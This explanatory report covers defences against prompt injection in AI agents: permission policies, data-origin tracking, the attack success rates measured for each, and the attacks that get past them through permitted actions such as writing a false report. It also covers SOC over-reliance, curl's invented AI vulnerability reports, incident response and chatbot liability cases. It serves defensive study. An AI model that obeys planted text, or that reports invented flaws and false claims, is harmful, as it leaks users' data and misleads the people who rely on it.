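| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average against Progent than the standard one. However, its softer wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to about 26%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

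The test provides almost no evidence of how well Progent would protect an email assistant. The model ignored every planted instruction in the email, calendar and file tasks even without Progent, so there were no successful attacks for Progent to prevent. The researchers also tested only one defence and one style of attack. They didn't try attacks that use only actions the rules permit, which are the obvious next step for an attacker.

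Ma and colleagues tested more systems, and their adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, no more often than the static attack. They also tested ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it traces back to the user. Even with the vague requests that weakened text filters, the attack succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE.

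Systems that track the origin of data, such as CaMeL and ROPE, don't depend on how planted text is worded, because rewording an email doesn't change who sent it. Ma and colleagues add that this holds only if the policy is correct.

### How much depends on the written policy?

Aljumaily and colleagues measured this by giving the same agents progressively stricter rules. They ran two small Qwen models on 13 short tasks with static attacks, for 156 attempts per model at each level of strictness. The percentages show how often the agents carried out the attacker's goal.

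| Rules outside the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| A list of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on the values given to tools | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on those values | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions specific to the task, with limits on confidential data | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The models proposed the attacker's action just as often under the strictest rules, in 64% and 84% of attempts. The difference in how many attacks succeeded came almost entirely from the software blocking those actions. For the email assistant, the list of tools would allow it to send email, while the strictest rules would allow it only to send this schedule to this person.

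The simple and stricter checks look equally good here only because the attacks did not disguise the values. In a separate test of 33 harmful actions, some of them disguised, the simple checks would have let through 18, the stricter checks 6, and the task-specific permissions 1.

The strictest rules did not reduce the completion rate for ordinary tasks on these short assignments. The smaller model's rate rose from 50% to 71% because the rules stopped it from taking unauthorised actions by mistake. Least privilege can therefore limit some of the damage from a model's own errors, including hallucinations.

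### Harm without a forbidden action

All the attacks that got past the strictest rules in that test involved the same task. The agent had permission to write a status report, and the planted text made it write a false one. The rules didn't stop this because a rule about who may write a report can't check whether the report is true. On the larger model, 12 of 156 attempts (7.7%) succeeded, and those 12 were all the attempts at that task.

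Planted text might likewise make an email assistant leave a contract deadline out of a summary, as in one scenario from the public competition. The assistant would still have read only what it was allowed to read and answered the right person, so least privilege, the Rule of Two, CaMeL and Progent would not block the summary. They also would not block a log summary that omits an attack.

An attacker can also influence which permitted action the assistant chooses. If the user asks it to pick a supplier from several offers, planted text in one offer might make the assistant recommend that supplier. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope, because the assistant needs permission to recommend any of the suppliers.

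Records of who wrote something can be wrong from the start. Most of these systems trust whatever the user enters, including text pasted from web pages and emails, so they may treat a stranger's instruction as the user's own.

For some tasks, outside text has to determine the action. A user might ask the assistant to add any meeting requests in the inbox to the calendar. A strict system would need the user to approve each one, while a looser one would let strangers add entries. The looser rule may be reasonable for a calendar, since strangers can send invitations anyway and the user can delete unwanted entries, but it would be a poor rule for paying invoices.

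## How did organisations change their work when generative models arrived?

Organisations also needed rules and habits for staff, because software can block a forbidden action but can't make an analyst check a summary before trusting it. In 2023, some organisations banned chatbots after employees pasted in confidential data, while others approved one tool and limited what staff could enter. By 2026, some security teams were using models every day for reports and summaries. These teams worried most that staff would trust a wrong answer and miss an attack.

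### Bans and approved tools

In April 2023, Samsung's chip division found that engineers had uploaded sensitive company information to ChatGPT in three cases, as Jo (2023) reported in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*. One engineer had pasted confidential source code to check it for errors. Samsung then barred staff in its consumer devices division from using ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing's chatbot on their devices at work, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Elsewhere they could use chatbots, but could not enter company information or work-related personal information. Misuse could lead to "termination", according to an internal memo quoted by Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*.

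Samsung said the restriction would last until it had a secure way to use such tools. It was also reportedly building its own tools for translation, document summaries and software development. That was sensible, because a ban doesn't stop employees from wanting help with tasks such as fixing faulty code. A chief information security officer (CISO) at another company later described employees who forwarded work data to their private email so that they could put it into ChatGPT.

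That account comes from Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, who interviewed 25 people working in SOCs.

eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks for attacks, chose an approved tool instead. It did so in the same month as Samsung's ban, so the two approaches developed side by side. From 18 May 2023, its analysts could use GPT-4 through an internal gateway that let the company control and monitor use. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *LLMs in the SOC*. The agreement with OpenAI ruled out training on the queries and required deletion after 30 days. Analysts could enter public information and non-sensitive internal information, but nothing from the company's two confidential categories. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's own systems.

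Rules like these limit what a leak can expose, but they also withhold facts the model may need. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers and the model had no information showing that they were scheduled. An organisation that ran the model on its own machines could give it more information without sending data to an outside company. Almost all the interviewees considered this an easy way to reduce the risk of leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their SOCs.

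### AI browsers need different rules

The rules of 2023 were mostly about what people typed. A rule against pasting confidential data works only if employees decide what the model sees, and with AI browsers and agents they don't always. An AI browser can read whatever page is open, such as a customer's account, and may be able to act in any account where the employee is logged in, so someone could follow every rule written for ChatGPT in 2023 and still expose the same data. In LayerX's tests, a web page caused six AI browsers to copy users' passwords to an attacker without anyone typing a password into a chat.

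A company can block these browsers, or allow them only on sites where nobody is logged in. Either restriction is somewhat inconvenient, but telling staff to be careful about what they type would help very little.

Even an approved assistant can expose data that nobody pasted into it. A security tester in the interview study found a misconfigured Microsoft Copilot that gave access to every employee's salary. The fix in that case is to correct the assistant's permissions, since a list of forbidden inputs would not have prevented the exposure.

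Some newer rules therefore cover a model's output and the actions it may take. One CISO's policy limits the data staff may enter and forbids them to use unchecked AI output. The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, tells organisations to verify output against evidence and to have a person approve any high-impact action.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

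eSentire's gateway also produced an unusually detailed record of how analysts use a model at work. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over about ten months, ending in March 2024. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the record is useful for what people asked, and much less so for what a model can do.

The largest group of queries, 31%, were about commands. Analysts typically pasted in a command from an investigation and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, often as short as "make this better", and 11% were about code. Most exchanges were brief, and three quarters of the multi-step conversations contained only two or three queries. A few of the longer ones seem to have been about CVs and performance reviews.

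Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024, but it varied widely between analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly.

The researchers conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to understand evidence and kept the decisions for themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a statement from the Australian science agency, similarly reports that analysts preferred evidence and context. The queries are consistent with this conclusion but can't prove it, because they don't show what analysts did with the answers. For example, if an analyst asks what a command does and the model wrongly describes it as a routine software update, the analyst may close the alert. The model's answer would then in practice have determined the decision, even though the analyst never asked whether the command was part of an attack.

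The researchers did not grade the answers, so nobody knows how many were wrong. All the analysts were volunteers at one company. Ndichu and colleagues count the study among the few with evidence from real use, but rank it below peer-reviewed trials in working security operations centres. CSIRO plans a follow-up that covers two years and compares the logs with analysts' own accounts.

### What security teams trust models with

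Thurner and colleagues covered far more organisations, 17 in all, and spoke to analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. In interviews of about 80 minutes, participants listed possible uses for language models, placed each on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. They then had to argue against their own design. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation. They found 15 uses in six areas.

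| Area | Example from practice | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | An engineer used a model to write detection rules | A useful start, but it mixed up products |
| Detection | One SOC checked over 300 emails that had got past its spam filter | Promising for phishing, doubtful for raising alarms from logs |
| Incident analysis | An analyst tried a model for triage | Too generic, and most wanted help rather than automation |
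| Incident response | One SOC put automatic report writing into daily use | Good for reports, disputed for taking action |
| Communication | Staff drafted summaries for executives | A modest benefit |
| Knowledge | Staff summarised reports about new threats | Very useful |

Participants disagreed most about letting a model act during an incident. One analyst thought automatic action was too risky, while another thought delay was riskier, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Both analysts have a point, because the risk depends on the action, and disconnecting a hospital's patient monitors could be fatal while locking one person's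 account for a night is only annoying.

In both studies, models were popular for writing and explaining. Interviewees distrusted them for analysis, yet analysis accounted for much of what eSentire's analysts asked about. This is probably because the interviewees were thinking of a model that reaches a verdict by itself, while the eSentire analysts were asking about one command at a time.

Summaries may be less safe than their popularity suggests. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant deployed in a working SOC, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries written entirely by a model often contained errors or left out critical details. An executive who reads only the summary cannot notice such omissions. When analysts and the model wrote the summaries together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.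 Summaries were also easier to corrupt than labels in the tests of planted log text.

The interviews record what people said about their work, and some may have hidden unapproved use or exaggerated how carefully they check. People interested in language models were more likely to volunteer. Nineteen of the 25 participants were based in Europe, and ten came through the researchers' own contacts. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so a complaint about generic answers from early 2025 may not apply to a model released a year later, although a better model would still lack details such as a particular company's backup schedule.

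### Why missed attacks became the main fear

Near the end of each interview, the researchers asked participants to rate five risks: hallucination, bias, data leaks, over-reliance, and gradual decline in the model's performance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. Naming the risks may have made them seem more important, but participants had raised many concerns before they saw the list. Many participants also brought up prompt injection, which was not on the list.

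Security operations centres (SOCs) used to complain mainly about false alarms. Once a model filters the alerts, the more dangerous mistake is discarding a real attack, because nobody sees it. One CISO said their team had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

Most participants wanted models to risk false alarms rather than miss attacks, and to leave the final check to a person. This is reasonable when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted hour, but real attacks are so rare that a model leaning even slightly too far towards false alarms would fill the queue again. Tired analysts would then be tempted to accept whatever the model suggested, which the extra alerts were meant to prevent.

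Participants also recommended safeguards far more often than they used them. Nearly all named retrieval, but only one reported using it. The retrieval system the study describes was for training new employees, so it didn't check verdicts on alerts. The number using retrieval may be slightly higher, because another participant described a searchable knowledge base that sounds similar, and vendors may not disclose that their products use retrieval. Many participants also suggested training a model further on their own data, but none had done it, and several said they lacked the data or the expertise.

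Human review was the safeguard they reported using. Most described it as normal practice, but a few admitted they did not always check.

Despite these doubts, many felt they had little choice but to adopt the tools. One engineer described the pressure as "immense". Some of that pressure comes from sellers, who increasingly market autonomous AI for security operations centres, as Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*.

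### Seven reasons people stop checking

Participants mostly blamed over-reliance on people and working conditions rather than on the models. Thurner and colleagues sorted their explanations into seven human factors.

| Factor | How it leads someone to accept a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Someone who knows little about a subject trusts a suggestion more readily than an expert would |
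| Familiarisation | Someone who always uses the model gets worse at checking without it |
| Normalisation | Trust grows, and skipping the check slowly becomes the usual practice |
| Time pressure | Accepting the answer is the quickest way through a long queue |
| Burnout and fatigue | A tired person has less energy for doubt |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a clear and logical explanation |
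| Identification | Someone who shares a decision with a machine feels less responsible for it |

These factors reinforce one another. A SOC manager described how this might happen. People find that a model works well in their private lives and start using it at work. It works there too, so one day they skip the review because that's easier. They skip it again, and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody meant to hand over to it.

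Good performance makes this worse. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 alerts come from attacks and a model misses 4 of those 10, about the rate of the simplest method in the ALERT-BENCH test. An analyst who rechecked every alert the model closed would see roughly 2,500 correct decisions for each mistake. After a few hundred checks without an error, continuing would feel like a waste of time, even though the model was missing 40% of the attacks.

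The Australian Signals Directorate warns of over-reliance and "oversight fatigue". But in one of its examples, an organisation gradually gains confidence in an AI system's ability to suppress false alarms. That confidence is justified only if someone investigates a sample of the closed alerts, ideally without seeing the model's verdict first. Without that check, the organisation may just be getting used to the risk.

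Many participants hoped that models would give reasons and sources, so that people could check them. Others pointed out that citations can be unreliable and that a model can argue well for a wrong conclusion. An explanation may therefore increase trust in a bad answer. Another approach is to make analysts wait for the model's answer, so that they think about the case first. Research cited by Singh and colleagues found that this can reduce over-reliance, but people may then ignore the model when it is right.

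One SOC requires at least two people to approve a new response plan before anyone uses it. This also helps with the last factor, because two named people remain responsible. But requiring this approval for every alert would be far too slow.

### The tool that helps juniors needs an expert

Several participants thought language models were most useful to junior staff. The CISO with the training assistant said that new employees became productive much faster, which mattered because turnover in one office was high. An engineer liked that juniors could search a knowledge base for answers, which left senior staff free for more important work.

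Other participants argued that only an expert can reliably spot a model's mistakes. If both groups are right, the people who gain most from the tool are the least able to tell when it's wrong. If juniors also stop bringing questions to senior colleagues, those colleagues lose a chance to notice that a junior has misunderstood an alert.

Relying on models may also erode skills in the longer term, because junior analysts become experts partly by working through ordinary alerts. One analyst compared the likely loss to the way people have forgotten how to read paper maps, and feared a generation of staff who could not run a security operations centre (SOC) without a model. People have made similar predictions about many earlier tools, but if this one proved right, a SOC would notice the loss at a bad time, for example during an outage or when an attacker had compromised the model.

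Neither workplace study can show how serious the conflict is, because Singh and colleagues did not report how use varied with experience and the interviews collected opinions. Thurner and colleagues propose testing this directly by having senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model.

Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to give junior analysts answers they can check themselves. They can look up what a command does in the software's manual, or search the logs for a connection the model claims to have found. It is much harder to verify whether a strange pattern of logins is innocent, so that question should probably still go to a senior colleague.

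### How curl dealt with invented vulnerability reports

The maintainers of curl had no choice about dealing with AI, because other people used it to write to them. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. It ran a bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), written by curl's lead developer in September 2025, says the project received three or four reports a week, which a team of seven assessed. Each assessment took between a few hours and several days and usually involved more than one person.

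During 2025, more and more vulnerability reports described flaws that did not exist. One example in the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) named a function that was not in the code and described a made-up debugging session and a crash that never happened. A model can produce such a report very quickly, but maintainers have to search the code and try to reproduce the crash before they can dismiss it.

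The bounty also rewarded guessing, much as many AI tests do, because a correct report could earn money and senders lost almost nothing by submitting a false one.

LWN reports that Stenberg first tried milder measures. He asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

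At the end of January 2026, curl announced the end of its bug bounty and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to GitHub. The flood of reports largely stopped. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he could not tell whether ending the rewards or changing platforms had caused the drop. GitHub suited the team poorly, partly because it sent full reports by email and did not let the team publish rejected ones. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

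The reports came back, but most were now accurate. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the AI boom, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. When asked what the project had done to raise the quality, Stenberg (posting as bagder) replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty may explain the quiet February, but better tools more likely explain why invented reports did not return. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described invented reports as practically gone since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

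Accurate reports created more work because the maintainers couldn't simply dismiss them. In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the break as "fine". One report arrived by private email and went unanswered, no emergency came up, and the maintainers returned to work they had neglected. In early August it was still unknown whether attackers had benefited.

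Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes a stretch of about ten new reports a day, which would take 20 hours a day to handle even at two hours each. On 26 October, curl therefore began handling reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, after a sharp rise in AI-assisted changes that some senders did not seem to understand.

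In November, curl got 45 reports at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the results:

| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. Someone who relied on the model and applied the suggested fix would have introduced into curl the vulnerability that the report warned about.

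Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. The main error was to label ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, though the project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many of the flaws that AI tools find in curl matter little in practice because they depend on combinations of options that real users are unlikely to choose. The SOC staff had a similar complaint about models that lacked information about their networks.

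Anthropic's service also suggested fixes for many of the reports. A few of the fixes were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open.

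## Who answers for the remaining risk, and what happens after an incident?

The organisation that runs a model is usually responsible for what the model does. A Canadian tribunal and several German courts have held companies responsible for false statements by their AI systems. Within the organisation, someone has to decide in advance how much risk to accept, keep records that would show what went wrong, and know who may switch the system off. Prompt injection is harder to manage than an ordinary software flaw because no patch removes it completely.

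### Who owns the risk?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after defences are in place. Someone has to accept it, reduce it further or avoid it. David C advises risk owners to expect prompt injection to remain a residual risk, whatever product they buy.

Organisations usually record such risks in a register. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) suggests giving generative AI its own category there and rating each risk by impact, likelihood and velocity, meaning how fast the harm would follow. The sample entry describes an injection that makes a model leak sensitive data. It rates impact and velocity as high and likelihood as medium, and lists the owner as "CISO / Chief AI Officer".

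One owner would be better than two, since each may assume the other is dealing with the problem. The "medium" rating is also hard to defend, because attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0.5% and 8% of the time, depending on the test. Impact is easier to establish because it depends on the assistant's tools, not on the attack success rate. It makes sense to start with impact, then ask for test results on the organisation's own tasks.

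OWASP describes four responses to a risk: reduce it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. Insurance can transfer the cost but not the damage to the organisation's reputation. OWASP reserves acceptance for risks with low impact and low likelihood, so its own sample entry would not qualify. An organisation facing that risk would have to add controls or give up that use of the system.

Giving up a use case is sometimes right, as David C also advises. Paying invoices without review is a plausible example, because a single successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves. It also helps to ask whether the task needs a model at all. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires organisations to document the problem they want to solve and the security risks when they decide whether to build an AI system.

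### What should the logs contain?

An investigator can't simply rerun the model to see what happened, because the same input may produce a different answer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from a project of the standards body OASIS, therefore recommends preserving the raw output along with everything that went into the model. These are the most useful records for an agent:

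| Record | What it can show after an incident |
|---|---|
| Full input, including retrieved documents | The planted text and where it came from |
| System prompt and model version | Which instructions and which model were in use |
| Raw output | What the user or the next program received |
| Tool calls, including failed ones | What the agent did and what it tried to do |
| User identity and session number | Whose access the agent used, and which events in other systems belong together |
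| Number of tokens | Unusually heavy use, such as a long, pointless task |

Failed tool calls can give an early warning, but many have ordinary causes, such as a model leaving out a required field. The failures worth investigating are attempts at something the user never requested. This warning depends on strict permissions. If an assistant may send email to anyone, an injected request to forward the inbox succeeds the first time and leaves no failed call.

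ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends that they analyse the logs. Logs that nobody analyses may still help after an incident, but they won't give an early warning.

Full logs pose a considerable privacy risk. An email assistant's log contains a copy of every message the assistant read, including messages the user has since deleted. A thief who reached the log could read them without attacking the assistant. OWASP warns that storing prompts may raise privacy concerns.

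Deleting logs quickly reduces that danger but can destroy evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance imagines a team that discovers an attacker has been exploiting its assistant for three weeks. If the team kept logs for only seven days, it would have no record of the first two weeks. One compromise is to keep tool calls for months and full text for a shorter time, and to let few people read the full text. The team could also keep a hash of each document the assistant read. It could then check whether the assistant had read a known planted document without storing everyone's mail, though this works only if the text is identical.

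### Responding to a suspected injection

Suppose the log shows that an employee's email assistant has sent a contract to an address nobody recognises. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests classifying the incident first, then judging its severity by whether sensitive data got out, whether the assistant changed anything, whether the incident is still going on, and whether the assistant has broad permissions. In this case data has already got out, so the team should act at once.

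The guides from OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI cover most of the steps that follow:

1. Stop the assistant from acting. An engineer disconnects its tools but leaves its memory, conversations and documents untouched.
2. Copy the evidence. The team saves the system prompt, the user's request, the retrieved documents, the raw answers, the tool calls and the assistant's memory.
3. Revoke every credential the assistant could use, and test that the old ones no longer work. Cline deleted the wrong credential, and someone used the valid one eight days later.
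4. Establish what the assistant did. The team compares the tool calls with records from other systems, such as the mail server, and checks whether other employees' assistants read the same email.
5. Remove the planted text from every place where a model might read it again. In a RAG system, this includes the search index, which may still contain a document after someone deletes the original.
6. Clean the assistant's memory. The team deletes entries that came from the planted text, or restores a copy from before the attack.
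7. Try to reproduce the attack, then reconnect the tools in stages and watch the assistant closely.

The order of steps in an incident response matters. The Coalition for Secure AI lists resetting the assistant's memory and purging the conversation among its first containment measures. These would destroy evidence unless the team had already made copies, as the Coalition also advises. OWASP leaves replacing keys until after containment, which may be too late, because an attacker who has copied a key can use it without the assistant.

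The Coalition for Secure AI also provides an injection playbook that software can run, but it covers much less. The software scans for known attack templates and stops if it finds none. If it finds one in a retrieved document, it filters the document, alerts the SOC and logs the event. The agent keeps running with its credentials, and the playbook has no explicit step for finding out what the agent has already done. A team that relied on the playbook could clean up the email without noticing that the contract had been stolen.

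Someone also needs authority to switch the assistant off. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team advises. An engineer who sees an agent sending out contracts at 2 a.m. should probably be able to disconnect its tools before consulting the lawyers.

If analysts use a model to summarise the evidence, its input will include the planted text. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

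### Who has to be told?

Most reporting laws base the duty to report on what was lost or disrupted, and prompt injection has no special exemption. If an assistant follows planted instructions and leaks a contract containing personal data, the company may have the same duties as if someone had stolen a laptop with the contract on it. If the assistant ignores the instructions, there is usually nothing to report.

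The Coalition for Secure AI points to three sets of EU rules: GDPR for breaches of personal data, NIS2 for critical infrastructure and DORA for financial institutions. In the US, all 50 states have breach notification laws, and HIPAA covers health information. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, provides for incident reports from critical infrastructure operators. One incident at a bank could fall under several of these laws, and the deadlines are strict, so the bank may have to send a first notice before it knows everything the assistant did.

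Another company may also hold the necessary evidence. In the ShadowLeak attack, data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer could not have recorded the transfer. ETSI recommends that developers and operators help users contain an incident, and that contracts with users set out how. It is better to negotiate these terms before the first incident.

### When there is no intruder

A harmful hallucination needs a response too, but many procedures assume an attacker. According to the consultancy RockCyber, the US federal playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity. OWASP defines an AI incident more broadly, to include harm from a system's own errors. A company whose procedures cover only attacks may have nobody assigned to respond when its chatbot invents a refund rule.

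The team should still begin by saving what the model read, because planted text may have caused the false answer. If the team finds no planted text, it has no credentials to revoke and no attacker to remove. The main job is to find everyone who received the false answer and everything they did because of it.

For the invented refund rule, the company would stop the chatbot from answering questions about refunds and show customers the written policy instead. It would then search the logs for similar answers, not just the exact sentence, since the model may have worded the rule differently for each customer. Microsoft points out that a system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one. Finally, the company would contact the affected customers and decide whether to honour what the chatbot promised.

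If the model invented a threat, the SOC team might have to reconnect a server it took offline in response, or restore firewall rules. The team should also reopen other alerts that the model closed or escalated for the same false reason.

### Does an injection flaw get a number?

Security teams track known flaws by CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. EchoLeak received one, CVE-2025-32711. It fitted the system well because it affected a particular product, researchers could describe the attack route, and it had a fix.

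A model's general tendency to obey planted text fits the CVE system much less well. Claude Opus 5 followed 0.2% of the injections in one test, but no patch will bring that rate to zero, and the next model will have a different one. A company that checks its software only for unfixed CVEs would therefore miss this risk.

A related problem is that CVSS, the usual system for scoring severity, rates an attack's complexity only as low or high. An injection that works once in 200 attempts doesn't clearly fit either rating, and an attacker who can send 200 emails may not be deterred by the low success rate. The published score is also the same for every customer, even though the same injection might expose a lunch menu at one company and every employee's salary at another. Organisations can adjust the score for their own systems, but they have to do that work themselves.

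Developers don't agree on what they should fix. After the BioShocking report, OpenAI fixed its browser but Perplexity declined to act. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which would at least tell researchers where to send a report. But someone also has to read the reports, and Cline acted on Adnan Khan's only after Khan had made the flaw public.

A company that runs a bug bounty has to decide how often an attack must work to qualify. If it paid for any single success, people could run a weak attack a thousand times and submit the one result that worked, but requiring success every time would exclude attacks that pose a real danger. A sensible rule might require a minimum success rate over a fixed number of attempts, along with proof of harm, such as data leaving a test account.

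### How many clean runs show that a fix works?

After fixing an ordinary bug, a developer repeats the input that caused the fault and checks that the fault is gone. Microsoft notes that this test doesn't work for AI, because a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something else tomorrow.

Suppose an injection succeeded in a fraction $p$ of attempts before the fix. If the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ new attempts is

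$$(1-p)^n$$

If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a useless fix still has a 36% chance of passing 20 attempts in a row. The table shows how many clean attempts the team needs to bring a useless fix's chance of passing below 5%.

| Success rate before the fix | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

This tests only one wording, and an attacker can write another. The team should therefore test variations too and keep all the tests to rerun later, because a new version of the model may undo the improvement. ETSI recommends repeating security testing after every major update. Many companies rent their models from a developer, so they also need to know when the developer changes them.

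Controls outside the model are easier to verify. If the assistant loses permission to email strangers, the team can check that restriction directly, and the result doesn't depend on how the injection is worded.

### What the standards require

ETSI's standard, adopted in December 2025, requires operators, the organisations that deploy a system, to test it before deployment, limit its permissions to those it needs, and create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery. It recommends that they use independent security testers and be able to restore a known good state.

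Developers must tell operators about security threats that the developers cannot resolve, and operators must pass this information on to users. A company therefore can't leave prompt injection out of its product documents. The standard also says that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls.

The standard's introduction names indirect prompt injection, but the attacks the standard lists for threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two extract information about training data. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate. It never mentions hallucination, although it requires operators to tell users about limitations and potential failures. An organisation could probably meet most of the standard's requirements on paper and still run an agent that is easy to attack.

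NIST revised its general guide to incident response in 2025. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the revision replaces a fixed sequence of steps with six continuing functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The guide isn't specific to AI, so the coalition adds the details, such as listing which tools a model can use. NIST's control overlays for language models and agents are more specific. In May 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote about joint guidance on agents from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and its partners. The firm's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) listed NIST's work on agent standards among the reasons to expect stricter compliance demands.

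### Who pays for a chatbot's false answer?

In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the refund.

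In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

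Nobody established that Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated, although OWASP presents the case as a hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released. The false answer may have come from an outdated script. The tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, so the decision is more useful as a guide to liability than as an example of hallucination. As a small-claims decision, it also has limited weight elsewhere.

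A German court reached a similar result in May 2026 about a system that did use AI. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, told visitors that its two managing directors were specialists in aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but have no specialist qualification. According to the judgment, available from the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website had never described them as specialists, though it had advertised other doctors who were. The model may have combined information about the two groups.

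Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains the ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against Aesthetify. The company argued that its AI operated largely on its own. The court held that Aesthetify was responsible for the tool and could influence it through instructions and a keyword filter, so the false answers counted as the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had already switched the chatbot off, adjusted it and switched it back on, but had refused to sign a promise not to repeat the claims. A company has reason to fear such a promise if its model might repeat a falsehood at any time, but the court still ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

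Other German courts have applied similar reasoning to false statements about third parties. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling over the chatbot Grok's false claim that an association received government money. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and treated the summaries as Google's own content.

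The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the decision as needed accountability in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* The court's view seems realistic, since even trained security analysts admit they don't always check. In June, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal.

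DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their website chatbots say. The Air Canada decision doesn't go quite that far, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Under that test, records of testing and corrections could help a company's defence. Crowell & Moring similarly advises companies to build "defensible records of risk mitigation".

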